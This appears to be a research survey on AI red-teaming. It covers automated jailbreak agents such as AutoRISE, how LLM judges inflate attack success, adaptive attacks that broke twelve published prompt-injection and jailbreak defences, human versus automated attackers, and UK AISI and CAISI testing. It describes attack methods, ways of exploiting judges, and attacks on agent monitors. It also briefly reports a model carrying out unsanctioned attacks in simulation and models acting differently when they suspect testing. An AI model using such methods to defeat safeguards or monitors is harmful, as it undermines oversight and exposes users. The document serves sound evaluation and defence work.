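All five quantities range from roughly 0 to 1. Suppose the current version succeeds half the time and scores 0.5 on each of the other four measures, for a total of 0.5. An edit that raises the success rate to 60% but cuts each of the other measures to 0.3 scores only 0.48, so the agent discards it. Before each edit, the agent also read sample replies, the judges' reasons and the success rate of each technique. It wrote a theory of why the score had changed and made an edit to test it.

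To test whether this freedom helped, the researchers ran three versions of the agent for 30 rounds each against GPT-4.1. Over the last 13 rounds, attacks succeeded 46% of the time when the agent could change only numerical settings, 64% when it could also add prompt templates, and 79% when it could rewrite the whole file. These results are consistent with the freedom to write code making attacks more successful, but the test had only one target.

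The researchers then made two collections of 200 successful prompts, one from a run against four mid-range models and the other from a run against two stronger ones. They tested both on 11 models from five families. The abstract mentions seven existing jailbreak datasets for comparison, while the results list eight baselines. The main claim, an average gain of 17 points, comes from the first collection and the five models that the agent had not practised on. The best existing dataset on average was JBDistill-Bench:

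| Model | Success rate, AutoRISE | Success rate, JBDistill-Bench | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 88.0% | 37.0% | +51.0 |
| Phi-4-mini | 65.0% | 41.6% | +23.4 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 23.0% | 24.6% | −1.6 |
| Grok 4 | 21.0% | 10.6% | +10.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.0% | 1.2% | +1.8 |
| Average | 40.0% | 23.0% | +17.0 |

Nearly nine-tenths of the gain comes from two small models, and one of them is a smaller version of GPT-4.1, which the agent had practised on. On Grok 4, another existing dataset did better than AutoRISE, at 28.6%. The second collection reached 8.5% against GPT-5.2, compared with 1.4% for the best existing dataset.

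The comparison also favoured AutoRISE. Its prompts were new, and the researchers had kept only those that the judges had already counted as successes. They sent the older prompts exactly as published, although developers may have trained their models to refuse them. Some of the older datasets, such as HarmBench, are mainly lists of harmful requests with no jailbreak attached. The result therefore doesn't show that the agent would beat a fresh run of PAIR or TAP with the same budget.

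The low cost may matter more than the 17 points. Both runs together took about 15 hours and $116, and the judges accounted for more than half of the spending in each. At that price, a team could build a new collection for every new model.

### Dreadnode: from a stated goal to a finished test

AutoRISE needs someone to set up the test program. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026) describes an agent meant to remove most of that work. All three work for Dreadnode, which sells the red-teaming platform the agent runs on.

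An operator asks the agent, for example, to find out whether a certain model will produce malware. The agent chooses an attack, transforms and a judge, writes a program that combines them, runs it and reports the results. The operator can then ask for a different attack without explaining the task again. The library has more than 45 attacks, 450 transforms and 130 automatic scoring methods. Unlike PyRIT, garak and promptfoo, it includes attacks on image classifiers.

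Dheekonda and colleagues tested the agent on Llama Scout, an open model from Meta, with 68 goals that included harmful content and biased writing. They used only three of the attacks and four of the transforms, so the test did not use most of the library. The agent ran 674 attacks in about three hours, and the researchers report a success rate of about 85%.

That figure is hard to defend. It divides the 573 "findings" by the number of attacks, but the system classed only 401 attacks as full jailbreaks and 20 as partial ones. The other 152 findings must therefore be attacks that the system itself classed as refusals, and it graded exactly 152 findings as low severity. The success rate was 59.5% if only full jailbreaks are counted. The same model, Kimi K2, wrote the attacks and judged them.

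The paper's subtitle, "From Weeks to Hours", compares the hours taken by the Llama Scout test with the researchers' general description of manual work as taking weeks. They did not time people testing the same 68 goals with an existing toolkit. They acknowledge that a full test would take days, based on the company's own experience, and that they have not compared the agent's choice of attacks with an expert's. The agent plausibly saves a lot of programming time, but nobody has measured how much.

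### Why most of a judge's alarms can be false

Suppose a target is hard to break, and only 1% of 10,000 attacks succeed. The judge catches 90% of the successes and wrongly flags 5% of the failures. It therefore flags 90 of the 100 successes and 495 of the 9,900 failures, so only about 15% of its 585 flags are correct. A report based on this judge would give a success rate of 5.9%, almost six times the true one.

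In general, if s is the true success rate, c the share of successes the judge catches and f the share of failures it wrongly flags, the share of flags that are real is

sc / (sc + (1 − s)f).

Statisticians call this share the judge's precision, and it depends heavily on how often the target model fails. For a weak model that fails half the time, 95% of the same judge's flags would be correct, but for a model that never fails, all of them would be false and the reported attack success rate would still be 5%. A developer who cut the true rate from 1% to zero would see the reported rate fall only from 5.9% to 5%. Judges therefore become less useful as models become safer, unless the judges' false alarm rate falls too.

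### How accurate judges are in practice

Many researchers report that their judge's verdicts match people's about nine times out of ten. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm and colleagues had people label 600 jailbreak attempts. Two people independently labelled a fifth of them, and where the judge's verdict differed from the human label, someone relabelled the reply without seeing the earlier verdicts. The judge's verdicts matched 89% of the final labels, but it wrongly flagged 2.3% of the failed attempts and missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks. These are good figures for a judge, and the misses suggest that the leaderboard understates how vulnerable some models are. But if only 1% of attacks succeeded, about three-quarters of the attempts this judge flagged would be false positives.

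Some judges mostly miss harmful replies, while others mostly raise false alarms. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports 93% agreement on 200 replies, and in 13 of the 14 disagreements the judge had missed something harmful. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared four judges with human labels on 596 replies. A classifier built for the task caught 97% of the harmful replies, but about one in six of the replies it flagged was harmless. Three small general-purpose models with written instructions rarely flagged harmless replies but caught only 6% to 65% of the harmful ones. Gao did not tune the instructions, so better ones might have helped.

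A different judge can even change which model looks safer. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which the measured attack success rate was 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet when fixed rules were used to judge success. With ChatGPT as the judge, the rate was 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports the most pessimistic results. People labelled 6,642 replies that an automated judge had flagged as harmful, and found that only 1,437 (22%) were. The researchers then gave four other automated judges a selection of these replies, half of them harmful, and on average the judges did little better than guessing. This suggests that a second automated judge is a poor way to check which of the first one's flags are correct. Judges may do better on ordinary replies, because the selection left out everything the first judge had passed as safe, including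 the plain refusals that judges usually get right.

Panels of judges have a similar weakness. For some kinds of request, the four judges agreed almost unanimously but were wrong. The judges on AutoRISE's panel came from three companies, which may reduce shared mistakes but does not rule them out.

### When the search exploits the judge

A search keeps whatever prompts the judge rewards, so it can end up optimizing for the judge's errors. Suppose a well-defended model gives real help with one prompt in 10,000, but one prompt in 100 draws a harmless reply that the judge mistakes for help, perhaps because it has confident headings and numbered steps. The search will almost certainly find the second kind first, then produce variations that cause the same mistake more and more often. The reported success rate will rise even though the model is as safe as before.

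*A Coin Flip for Safety* found signs that attacks can score well by exploiting the judge's errors. The best-of-N attack draws up to 10,000 replies to slightly altered versions of a request and keeps the one that the judge rates most harmful. In one comparison it appeared to be the most successful attack, but it was the least successful after correction for the judge's false alarms. Another attack uses the judge's score to guide each step of its search. In the attacks that the researchers tracked step by step, people saw no clear rise in harm as optimisation continued.

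Such mistakes also invalidate the usual calculations. *ATTCK-R* (2026) points out that a judge that misreads one conversation may misread similar ones, and that errors during a search change which conversations take place. Correcting the final verdicts cannot recover attacks that the search abandoned because of an earlier wrong verdict.

AutoRISE's fixed test program stopped the agent from changing its own score, but the agent still read the judges' reasons, so it could learn what influenced their scores. The same panel of judges then selected the 200 prompts for each collection and scored the final comparison. A judge not used in the search, or people reading a sample of the replies, could show whether the agent had learned to fool the panel.

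### Checking the judge

In the invented case above, experts could estimate the judge's precision without reading all 585 flags. If they checked 100 at random, they would find about 15 real successes, which would give the precision to within about seven percentage points. Multiplying the reported rate of 5.85% by the precision of 15.4% gives 0.9%, close to the true 1%. Gao recommends publishing this corrected rate next to the original one.

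Missed successes are much harder to estimate. The judge passed 9,415 replies as safe, and only ten of them were real successes, so a random sample of 100 would have about a 10% chance of including any. Testers can instead give the judge replies already known to be harmful and count how many it misses. Those replies should come from the same target and attacks. Gautam and colleagues checked AutoRISE's judges on 1,100 labelled examples from older benchmarks, which may not resemble what their agent produced.

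That check was still worthwhile. With the first set of instructions, the judges tended to flag any reply that engaged with a harmful topic, and only 66.5% of their flags were correct. The researchers rewrote the instructions to ask whether the reply would help someone cause harm, and the share of correct flags rose to 91.3%. The share of harmful replies that the judges caught fell from 90.6% to 86.0%.

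Another precaution is to collect several flagged replies for each goal instead of stopping at the first. If 15% of flagged replies are real successes and the errors are independent, ten flagged replies give about an 80% chance of at least one real success. Ten near-copies of the same reply give a much lower chance, so the flagged replies need to differ.

Attacks on agents are often easier to judge because they leave evidence outside the conversation, such as a deleted file or a payment from an account. *Defense-as-Skill* (2026) counted an attack as successful only if it had such an observable effect. When people checked the final results, the judge was right 98% of the time, and all its mistakes were claimed successes with no such effect. The web agents in *Who Pays the Price?* (2026) were harder to judge. People who could see the final state of the shopping carts, orders and profiles reviewed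 1,584 runs and agreed with the judge on 91% of them.

A dangerous answer about chemistry or biology leaves no such trace, and the person checking it may not know whether it would work. The red-teamers who labelled replies for Timm and colleagues were not scientists, so they checked whether an answer was specific and consistent enough for a specialist to assess. A specialist would still need to judge whether it would help someone build a weapon.

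## Twelve published defences, and how people compare with automated attackers

Even an accurate judge gives a misleading score if the attacks are weak. Researchers who publish a new defence often test it on a fixed list of old attacks, or run standard attack software without adjusting it to the defence. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences with adaptive attacks, which are tailored to each defence. These attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported success rates close to zero. Nasr and colleagues work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, and published the paper at the USENIX Security conference in 2026.

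### How the defences work

Three of the defences change only the prompt. Spotlighting marks the trusted text and tells the model to pay extra attention to it. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material to keep the model focused on it. RPO adds wording that software has optimised to prevent jailbreaks.

Another three train the model on examples of attacks. Circuit Breakers is meant to stop jailbreaks, while StruQ and MetaSecAlign are meant to stop prompt injection. Four more (Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor) are filters that run separately from the model and block whatever they flag as an attack.

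The last two defences rely on something the attacker is not supposed to know. Data Sentinel gives a detector model the untrusted text along with a small task, such as repeating a secret key. If the model fails to repeat the key, it has probably followed an instruction in the text instead. MELON runs an agent twice, the second time replacing the user's request with a harmless request for a summary. If the agent takes the same action both times, the instruction for that action probably came from the untrusted data.

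### The attacks and their budgets

The researchers did not use every attack on every defence. They chose the ones they thought most likely to work.

They used gradient search only against RPO, with the same method as Zou and colleagues. In each session of the reinforcement-learning attack, an attacker model made five attempts in a row at a test case and received the target's reply and a score after each one. It had 32 sessions per case, and training adjusted its parameters between sessions. The attacker model also received the part of each paper that explained how the defence worked.

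The search attack kept a grid of its best attempts, as Rainbow Teaming does. In each round, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote eight new versions and another model scored the results from 1 to 10. The search could query the target up to 800 times per case, but usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries.

The human attacks came from an online competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Competitors wrote text for an agent to read, watched its reasoning and actions, and tried again. They did not know which model they were attacking or whether it had a defence.

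### What the automated attacks achieved

The trained attacker succeeded on 98% of HarmBench goals against RPO and 100% against Circuit Breakers. Gradient search reached 96% against RPO. The trained attacker also succeeded against StruQ in every case. Against Data Sentinel, it had to get past the detector and make the model do a different task, such as looking for spam instead of judging the mood of a text. The model did the attacker's task with more than 80% accuracy, about as well as if it had no defence. MetaSecAlign's developers had reported a 2% attack success rate, but the search attack reached 96%.

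Nasr and colleagues tested the other seven defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent handles simulated office and travel tasks. The table compares the benchmark's standard attack, which is the same every time, with the adaptive search:

| Defence | Standard attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, GPT-5 Mini | Ordinary tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
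| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 81% | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 56% | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 71% | 58% |

The standard attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence. A researcher who used that attack to test a new defence on that model would therefore have reported a perfect score whether or not the defence worked.

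The attack success rate of "more than 90%" in the paper's summary depends on the model behind the defence. With GPT-5 Mini, the search never got above 81%. Nasr and colleagues think the search would have broken GPT-5 Mini too with a bigger budget, but they did not test this. Most of their results support their conclusion that prompt-based defences add no protection, but Spotlighting cut the success rate against GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47%. With about 80 test cases, a drop that large is unlikely to be chance alone, although the search's results varied a lot between runs.

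PIGuard held up best on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the agent completed only about half as many ordinary tasks with it. *PISmith* (2026) describes the same trade-off. It used a trained attacker to test eight defences against prompt injection, and none of them both resisted the attacker and kept the system useful.

One objection is that these attackers knew more than most real ones would. For example, the search had access to each filter's confidence score. Nasr and colleagues follow a 19th-century convention in security research of assuming that the enemy knows how the system works. They also measured how much this knowledge helped against MELON. On one model, the search succeeded 76% of the time without any knowledge of the defence and 95% with full knowledge.

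The study left out systems in which the agent fixes its plan before it reads any untrusted data, so it does not show that every possible defence fails. These systems were excluded because the attacks would have been bound to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. They suit only some tasks, since an agent often has to read something before it can decide what to do. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an adaptive attacker tried to extract secrets from nine defended systems. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only defence that held was ordinary software that checked the model's output before the user saw it, which leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. By the rule of three, the leak rate for similar attacks is probably below one in 5,000. Such software needs a definition of what to look for, which is easier to write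 for a password than for dangerous advice.

### People against the search attack

The competitors beat every challenge they faced. They found 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting, 178 on Prompt Sandwiching and 69 on MELON.

People and the search attack both attempted the same 29 scenarios. At least one person succeeded in every scenario, so people collectively scored 100%, while the search scored 69%. But this compares up to 500 people with a single run of a program. If one run had a 30% chance of success in a hard scenario, ten independent runs would have a 97% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.7^10). Nasr and colleagues also expect that repeated runs would have helped the search a lot.

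Only three competitors attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them scored 75%, about two scenarios more than the search's 69%, and the search beat the other two. The search was roughly as good as a very committed competitor, although three people are a small sample and they did not put equal effort into each scenario. The crowd's score still matters to a developer, because a popular product also faces many attackers.

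Success rates per attempt are much less informative here. On one challenge, 9.3% of submissions succeeded against an undefended Gemini 2.5 Flash and 23.8% succeeded when PromptGuard protected it. A filter is unlikely to make attacks easier, so the difference more likely reflects who took part in each challenge and how often they submitted weak attempts.

### Conversations against single messages

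A year earlier, people seemed to have a much larger lead. Li, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, hired experienced red-teamers to attack four defended versions of a small Llama 3 model, using 240 harmful requests from HarmBench. Up to three people tried each request, with up to 30 minutes per person, and they could converse with the model. Six automated attacks, including PAIR and gradient search, ran with their default settings and had to succeed with a single message.

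| Defence | People | Best single automated attack | All six automated attacks combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit Breakers | 51.7% | 5.4% | 8.3% |
| LAT | 75.4% | 5.8% | 10.0% |
| DERTA | 87.9% | 35.0% | 68.3% |
| CYGNET | 70.4% | 0% | 0% |

According to the paper's summary, people succeeded more than 70% of the time against defences where automated attacks had single-digit success rates. This fits the results for LAT and CYGNET, but people reached only 52% against Circuit Breakers, and automated attacks did fairly well against DERTA. The automated results for CYGNET also come from its developers' paper and may have been obtained with a different system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model).

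The experiment both replaced programs with people and let the attackers send more than one message. About 92% of the successful human jailbreaks on HarmBench took more than one turn, so the programs' single-message limit may explain much of the gap. Jain, Hartmann and Li tested automated attackers in *Adaptive Adversaries* that could see the target's earlier replies and change their approach. When only the first message was scored, these attackers succeeded 0–1% of the time.

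Li and colleagues warn against reading their results as a one-to-one comparison or as proof that people are better attackers. The results do show that the usual tests left out something ordinary users do all the time. The automated scores were also a poor guide to which defence was stronger. CYGNET looked safer than Circuit Breakers in the automated tests, yet people broke it more often.

The team also used a published method to try to remove a Llama 3 model's knowledge of dangerous biology, then tested whether attackers could recover it. People recovered the answers to 26 percentage points more of the 43 questions than the six automated attacks combined. But none of the testers had technical expertise in biosecurity, and they found these questions so hard that the researchers dropped the 30-minute limit. The experiment ended after 240 hours of work.

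### 214,271 attempts at 30 puzzles

Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025), in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, reached the opposite conclusion. The researchers, who work at Dreadnode, analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users of Crucible, the company's puzzle site, between February 2024 and March 2025. In each of the 30 puzzles, the user tries to get an AI system to reveal a hidden piece of text called a flag. Automated attacks had a success rate of 69.5%, compared with 47.6% for manual ones.

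These rates measure how often a user who tried a puzzle eventually solved it. Only 1.97% of all attempts succeeded. The "automated" group also includes users who mixed manual and automated work on the same puzzle. Those users solved it 63.1% of the time, compared with 76.9% for users who relied only on automation.

Mulla and colleagues describe automation as rare, and give 5.2% as both the share of users and the share of attacks that involved it. Their data suggest that 5.2% is instead the share of efforts (one effort is one user's work on one puzzle), since 347 of about 6,600 efforts involved automation. The paper gives an average of 472.5 attempts for automated sessions and 8.0 for manual ones. But it counts 868 automated sessions, which at 472.5 attempts each would come to about 410,000, nearly twice the total for the whole site. The numbers add up if the averages are per effort. In that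 case, the automated efforts made about three-quarters of all attempts, and averaged 59 times as many attempts per puzzle as manual efforts.

How the researchers identified automation adds to this imbalance. They first labelled sessions with more than 1,000 attempts as automated and those with ten or fewer as manual, then trained a classifier that relied most heavily on the number of attempts. Somebody who tried a puzzle five times and lost interest would count as a manual failure, so part of the 22-point gap is probably due to some people giving up sooner than others.

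Users also chose whether to automate. Those who can write an attack program are probably more skilled than the average visitor, and 41% of visitors never solved anything. Mulla and colleagues acknowledge that people also have more reason to automate on hard puzzles, but this does not seem to explain the gap. If the published manual solve rates are reweighted to match the puzzles on which people used automation, the manual average is still about 48%.

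The same kind of selection affects the comparison of speed. Successful manual users took a median of 1.5 minutes and successful automated users took 11.6 minutes, but few people would write a program for a puzzle they could solve in a minute or two.

The puzzles suit machines because a program can check at once whether a flag is right and keep trying without a person or an unreliable judge. One automated session failed 613 times before an odd variation worked. A person would probably have given up much sooner. Dreadnode later used 70 Crucible challenges for *AIRTBench* (2025), a test of AI agents' ability to attack other AI systems, because software can check the flags. The requests in the study by Li and colleagues have no flag, so several people had to read the replies to decide whether they were harmful.

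### Which comparisons are fair

The three studies therefore conflict less than they appear to from their headline figures. People did better than programs when only the people could hold conversations, while automation did better on puzzles with clear answers, where its users made far more attempts.

The comparison between the search attack and individual competitors is the fairest of these, because both faced the same defended agents and had to cause the same forbidden action. Li and colleagues' results fairly test the defences against realistic users, but they don't fairly compare people with software. The Crucible data show that persistent users with programs solve more puzzles, but not what would happen if a typical user started to automate.

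A better experiment would give people and programs the same scenarios, the same number of turns and the same judge, and report how much each achieved at several levels of cost. Cost matters because human red-teaming was, by Li and colleagues' estimate, orders of magnitude more expensive than the automated attacks of 2024. Results also depend on the size of the attacker's budget. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), the most robust model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, resisted 87% of attacks when the attacker had 150 queries, but only 66% at the largest budget.

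### How the instructions affect the results

The instructions testers receive also affect what they find. For example, Nasr and colleagues gave competitors more points for shorter attacks, which encouraged them to keep shortening attacks that already worked.

*On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 manual exercises and 190 automated methods. The instructions ranged from a single line to more than 500 words. Some told testers to find any bad behaviour, while others defined one risk in detail.

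The researchers then measured the effect of such differences in a simulation. They took five sets of instructions that Anthropic, Meta, UK AISI and others had written for human testers. A language model rewrote each set for three kinds of harm (physical harm, psychological harm and loss of autonomy) and at three levels of detail, producing 45 sets in total. For physical harm, the broadest version named only the general category, the next named loss of life, and the most specific asked about making a particular poison. The same attacker model followed each set to attack five open models, using PAIR to improve its prompts. Of the 22,500 attacks, 20,812 gave usable results.

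Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included examples and 14.4% when they did not. Including definitions of harm had the opposite effect, lowering the success rate from 18.7% to 15.1%. Short and long instructions both worked better than medium-length ones. More specific instructions reduced success for physical harm and loss of autonomy, but the most specific instructions worked best for psychological harm.

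The effect was especially strong for GLM-5.2, the largest model they tested. Attacks aimed at physical harm in general succeeded 13.9% of the time, compared with about 5% for either of the more specific versions. Feffer and colleagues think naming a severe harm triggers the model's refusals. A tester with only the specific instructions would have thought the model much safer. The broad instructions may also have produced milder harms, since the judge counted any reply that scored at least 6 out of 10 as a success.

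Overall, the kind of harm affected the odds of success almost as much as the choice of model. Switching to a different kind of harm typically changed the odds by a factor of 1.24, and switching models changed them by a factor of 1.31. Increases of that size would raise a 17% success rate to about 20% and 21% respectively. Both factors are rough estimates, because they come from only three kinds of harm and five models.

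The results for examples and definitions are less certain. Each of the five original documents either had them or did not, so another difference between the documents could be responsible. The testers were simulated by AI agents, and people may respond differently to the same instructions. Still, the results were similar when the researchers repeated the tests with a leading commercial model as the attacker and then as the target. Feffer and colleagues recommend that testers publish their instructions, or at least describe them, along with any success rate. A report may find little harm of a certain kind only because nobody asked the testers to look for it.

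### What people and machines each do better

People are still better at working out what to test. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) lists several strategies that people discovered and automated systems did not find on their own, including attacks spread over several turns. Once found, these strategies worked on many models. Nasr and colleagues noticed the same limit in their search attack, which tried many encodings, languages and disguises, but apparently only ones that people had already published. Chouldechova and colleagues also regard manual testing as critical for finding new kinds of attack.

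People also notice problems that a test does not measure. One of Li and colleagues' red-teamers found that a model with the Circuit Breakers defence could produce gibberish when asked an innocent question about what doctors do, because the answer mentioned disease. Measured by attack success rate, this would count as good security. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) cites research showing that automation gives broader coverage but lacks the understanding of context and the ethical reasoning needed to recognise real-world harm. Human testers do not always use this advantage. The 15 professional red-teamers interviewed for *Organization Matters* (2025) rarely considered users' views when assessing harm.

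Automated attackers are better than people at work that needs many attempts or has to be repeated after every change. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company used a trained attacker to look for weaknesses in its browser agent so that it could fix them before criminals found them. A human team could not repeat a search this thorough for every new version at a reasonable cost. Automated white-box attacks also find strange but effective inputs that people often miss.

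The human advantage in carrying out attacks has shrunk considerably since 2024. In Li and colleagues' tests of the Circuit Breakers defence, for example, six automated attacks together succeeded on 8.3% of HarmBench goals, while people succeeded on 51.7%. A year later, Nasr and colleagues' trained automated attacker succeeded on all the HarmBench goals. The two teams' set-ups differed, but the change is too large to dismiss. UK AISI has since reported that a fully automated attack beat an Anthropic defence against which people had only one complete success in more than 3,700 hours of testing.

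OpenAI's view of automated red-teaming has changed too. Its *Advancing red teaming with people and AI*, from the time of the o1 models, described scale as the main strength of automated methods, which still struggled to produce the successful attacks OpenAI wanted. In July 2026, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported on GPT-Red, an attacker model that OpenAI had trained against defender models that improved along with it. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI*, GPT-Red found a successful attack in 84% of test scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. GPT-Red can make far more attempts than people can, so these figures don't compare skill on equal terms. The result is still strong evidence that a company looking for prompt injections should now run a trained attacker, whatever other methods it uses.

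People's lead in inventing attacks may also be shrinking. In *AutoRedTeamer* (2025), attacks proposed by an AI agent succeeded 78% of the time, attacks devised by people succeeded 75% of the time, and a combination of the two did better than either. In the agent-swarm study, a ready-made collection of attack strategies helped weaker attacker models more than stronger ones, perhaps because the stronger models had already learned the strategies or could derive them. Neither result shows that a machine can identify a type of threat that nobody has thought of, such as a new way for criminals to misuse a product.

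Many professionals have been slow to combine the two approaches. Of the 15 red-teamers in *Organization Matters*, 11 had high hopes for automated tools but did not rely on the ones available in 2025. Early evidence for combining them is encouraging. *PersonaTeaming* (2026) found that people who worked interactively with automated red-teaming software tested models more effectively.

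## What two government institutes already do: UK AISI and CAISI

The British and American governments already have teams, UK AISI and CAISI respectively, that attack AI models using both expert testers and automated tools. The two sometimes test models together. UK AISI has far more money and is best known for finding jailbreaks, while CAISI has concentrated on agent hijacking and on models from China.

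### Names, money and powers

Both bodies began as AI safety institutes. Britain founded its institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. ADS, a trade body for aerospace and defence companies, reported in *UK AI Security Institute established* that the renamed institute would focus on the most serious risks, and not on bias or freedom of speech. It would also work with the national security community, including the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC).

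The American institute has changed its name twice. NIST (2025) announced in June 2025 that the US AI Safety Institute would become CAISI. By October 2026 it was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). The new name probably comes from an executive order that required the executive branch to use "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", described in Open Magazine's *Trump Announces 'Super Intelligence Force' to Coordinate US AI Policy*. Most of the centre's published tests still carry the name CAISI.

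| | UK AISI | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Parent body | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | NIST, part of the Department of Commerce |
| Main task | Research on the risks of advanced AI, to inform governments | Contact point for industry, and tests of US and foreign models for national security risks |
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff | No figure in its public description |
| Budget | £66 million a year | Up to $10 million for fiscal 2026 |
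| Access to models before release | By agreement with companies | By agreement with companies |
| Publications | Frequent research posts, papers and free software | Assessments of named models, research posts and draft guidance for public comment |

UK AISI also has priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing. Even without converting pounds to dollars, its budget is over six times CAISI's. The budget also pays for grants and research on subjects such as AI's influence on people, so the gap in red-teaming spending alone could be larger or smaller.

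CAISI's funding is also less secure. In June 2026 a committee of the House of Representatives voted unanimously for a bill that would establish the centre in law and authorise $20 million a year until 2032. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called this sum "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew how much the centre needed. He also proposed and withdrew an amendment to remove the bill's cap on how many "critical technical experts" the centre could hire. Even if the bill becomes law, Congress must still appropriate the money. Until a law establishes the centre, an administration can reshape it fairly easily.

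Neither institute can normally make a company hand over a model. CAISI describes its arrangements with developers as "voluntary agreements", and UK AISI calls its work with Anthropic and OpenAI "voluntary collaborations". Under these arrangements, the two institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in late 2024, before the models were released, and UK AISI later examined a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5. But a company can refuse, or offer less time and information than the testers want.

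In October 2026 the British government proposed to change this through a late amendment to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Smith (2026) reports in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that the clause would let the government inspect AI companies, test their platforms and require developers to test their models, with sanctions for those that refused. Smith objects that Parliament had little time to examine such broad powers, and that Britain depends on foreign models whose developers may respond by releasing them late. Smith cites research finding that 7% of model releases were delayed or withheld in Britain compared with the United States. The worry about delays is reasonable for a country without a leading developer of its own, but the figure predates the clause and doesn't show that government testing causes delays.

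### UK AISI's record of breaking models

UK AISI's red team looks for universal jailbreaks and does not count a single offensive reply as a success. By February 2026, the team had found jailbreaks for every model it had tested.

In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the team's work, Davies measured the strength of safeguards by how long the team needed to break them. One model's safeguards took about 10 minutes to break, while those of another model released six months later took more than seven hours. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes this as a roughly 40-fold improvement between model generations.

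The improvement is real, but the ratio is an imprecise measure of it, because it compares only two models and the first fell to a public attack that the team already knew. The 10 minutes was therefore the time the team took to apply an existing method, while the seven hours presumably included searching for a new one. Davies called time "a pretty rough metric" and said the team was working on better ones.

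The same talk also showed that protection varied by subject and by model. On one model, the team needed about five hours to get help with biological misuse but only about 10 minutes for other harmful subjects. Among the latest models from different companies, some took about 30 minutes and others about five hours. A company can therefore truthfully report strong safeguards in the area it has worked on, while people online quickly get the same model to produce other content it should refuse.

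Davies attributes the gains to deliberate investment, such as separate filters and extra training, and sees little sign that models become hard to jailbreak simply by becoming more intelligent. There has been much less progress on models whose weights anyone can download, because an attacker can alter the weights to remove the safeguards.

Seven hours of work to find a universal jailbreak is a serious obstacle for someone with a passing interest in causing harm. A hostile state could have one specialist do it in a working day, and would need to succeed only once. The measure is therefore useful for comparing safeguards against ordinary criminals, but it is weak evidence of whether a model could withstand an intelligence agency.

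In February 2026, UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reported that a fully automated attack had beaten commercial filters from Anthropic and OpenAI, and advised defenders to watch for suspicious patterns across many requests instead of judging each one alone. The institute told both companies about the attack before publishing, and both added specific countermeasures. It withheld the code, the attack strings, and some details of the method.

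The red team usually reports the attacks it finds to developers and helps fix the weaknesses, as it did with ChatGPT Agent, GPT-5 and Anthropic's filters. Security researchers disclose software flaws in a similar way, and UK AISI and the NCSC have studied how far that practice suits AI safeguards. Reporting to developers gets problems fixed without giving criminals instructions, but outsiders have to trust what the institute and the companies say about how well the fixes work.

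The team now tests for more than jailbreaks. UK AISI has also attacked the monitors that AI companies use to watch their own agents, and in September 2026 it reported that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software suppliers more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Such tests are harder to interpret when a model suspects it is being tested. Monitoring agents in real use could catch some of what the tests miss, but UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening.

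### CAISI's work on hijacked agents and Chinese models

CAISI is best known for its work on agent hijacking, including the tests with UK AISI that showed how misleading it can be to test agents only against old attacks. It has since tested models from the Chinese company DeepSeek for the same weakness. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that DeepSeek's models were more vulnerable to hijacking than leading American ones. In some cases, attackers could more easily get agents built on DeepSeek's models to send phishing emails, run malware or pass on a user's login details. This finding is more useful than a general intelligence score to a business that wants to give an agent access to its email.

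CAISI is not neutral between countries, because its mandate includes ensuring American "dominance" of international standards and opposing foreign rules that it considers burdensome for American technology. That is a reason to want its methods published, but it doesn't make the DeepSeek result wrong, and other evidence partly supports that result. In the Gray Swan competition, which people from companies and institutes in several countries helped design, attackers beat DeepSeek V3.1 in every scenario it faced. But attacks had the highest success rate per attempt against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, so a buyer could not judge a model's security by its country of origin alone.

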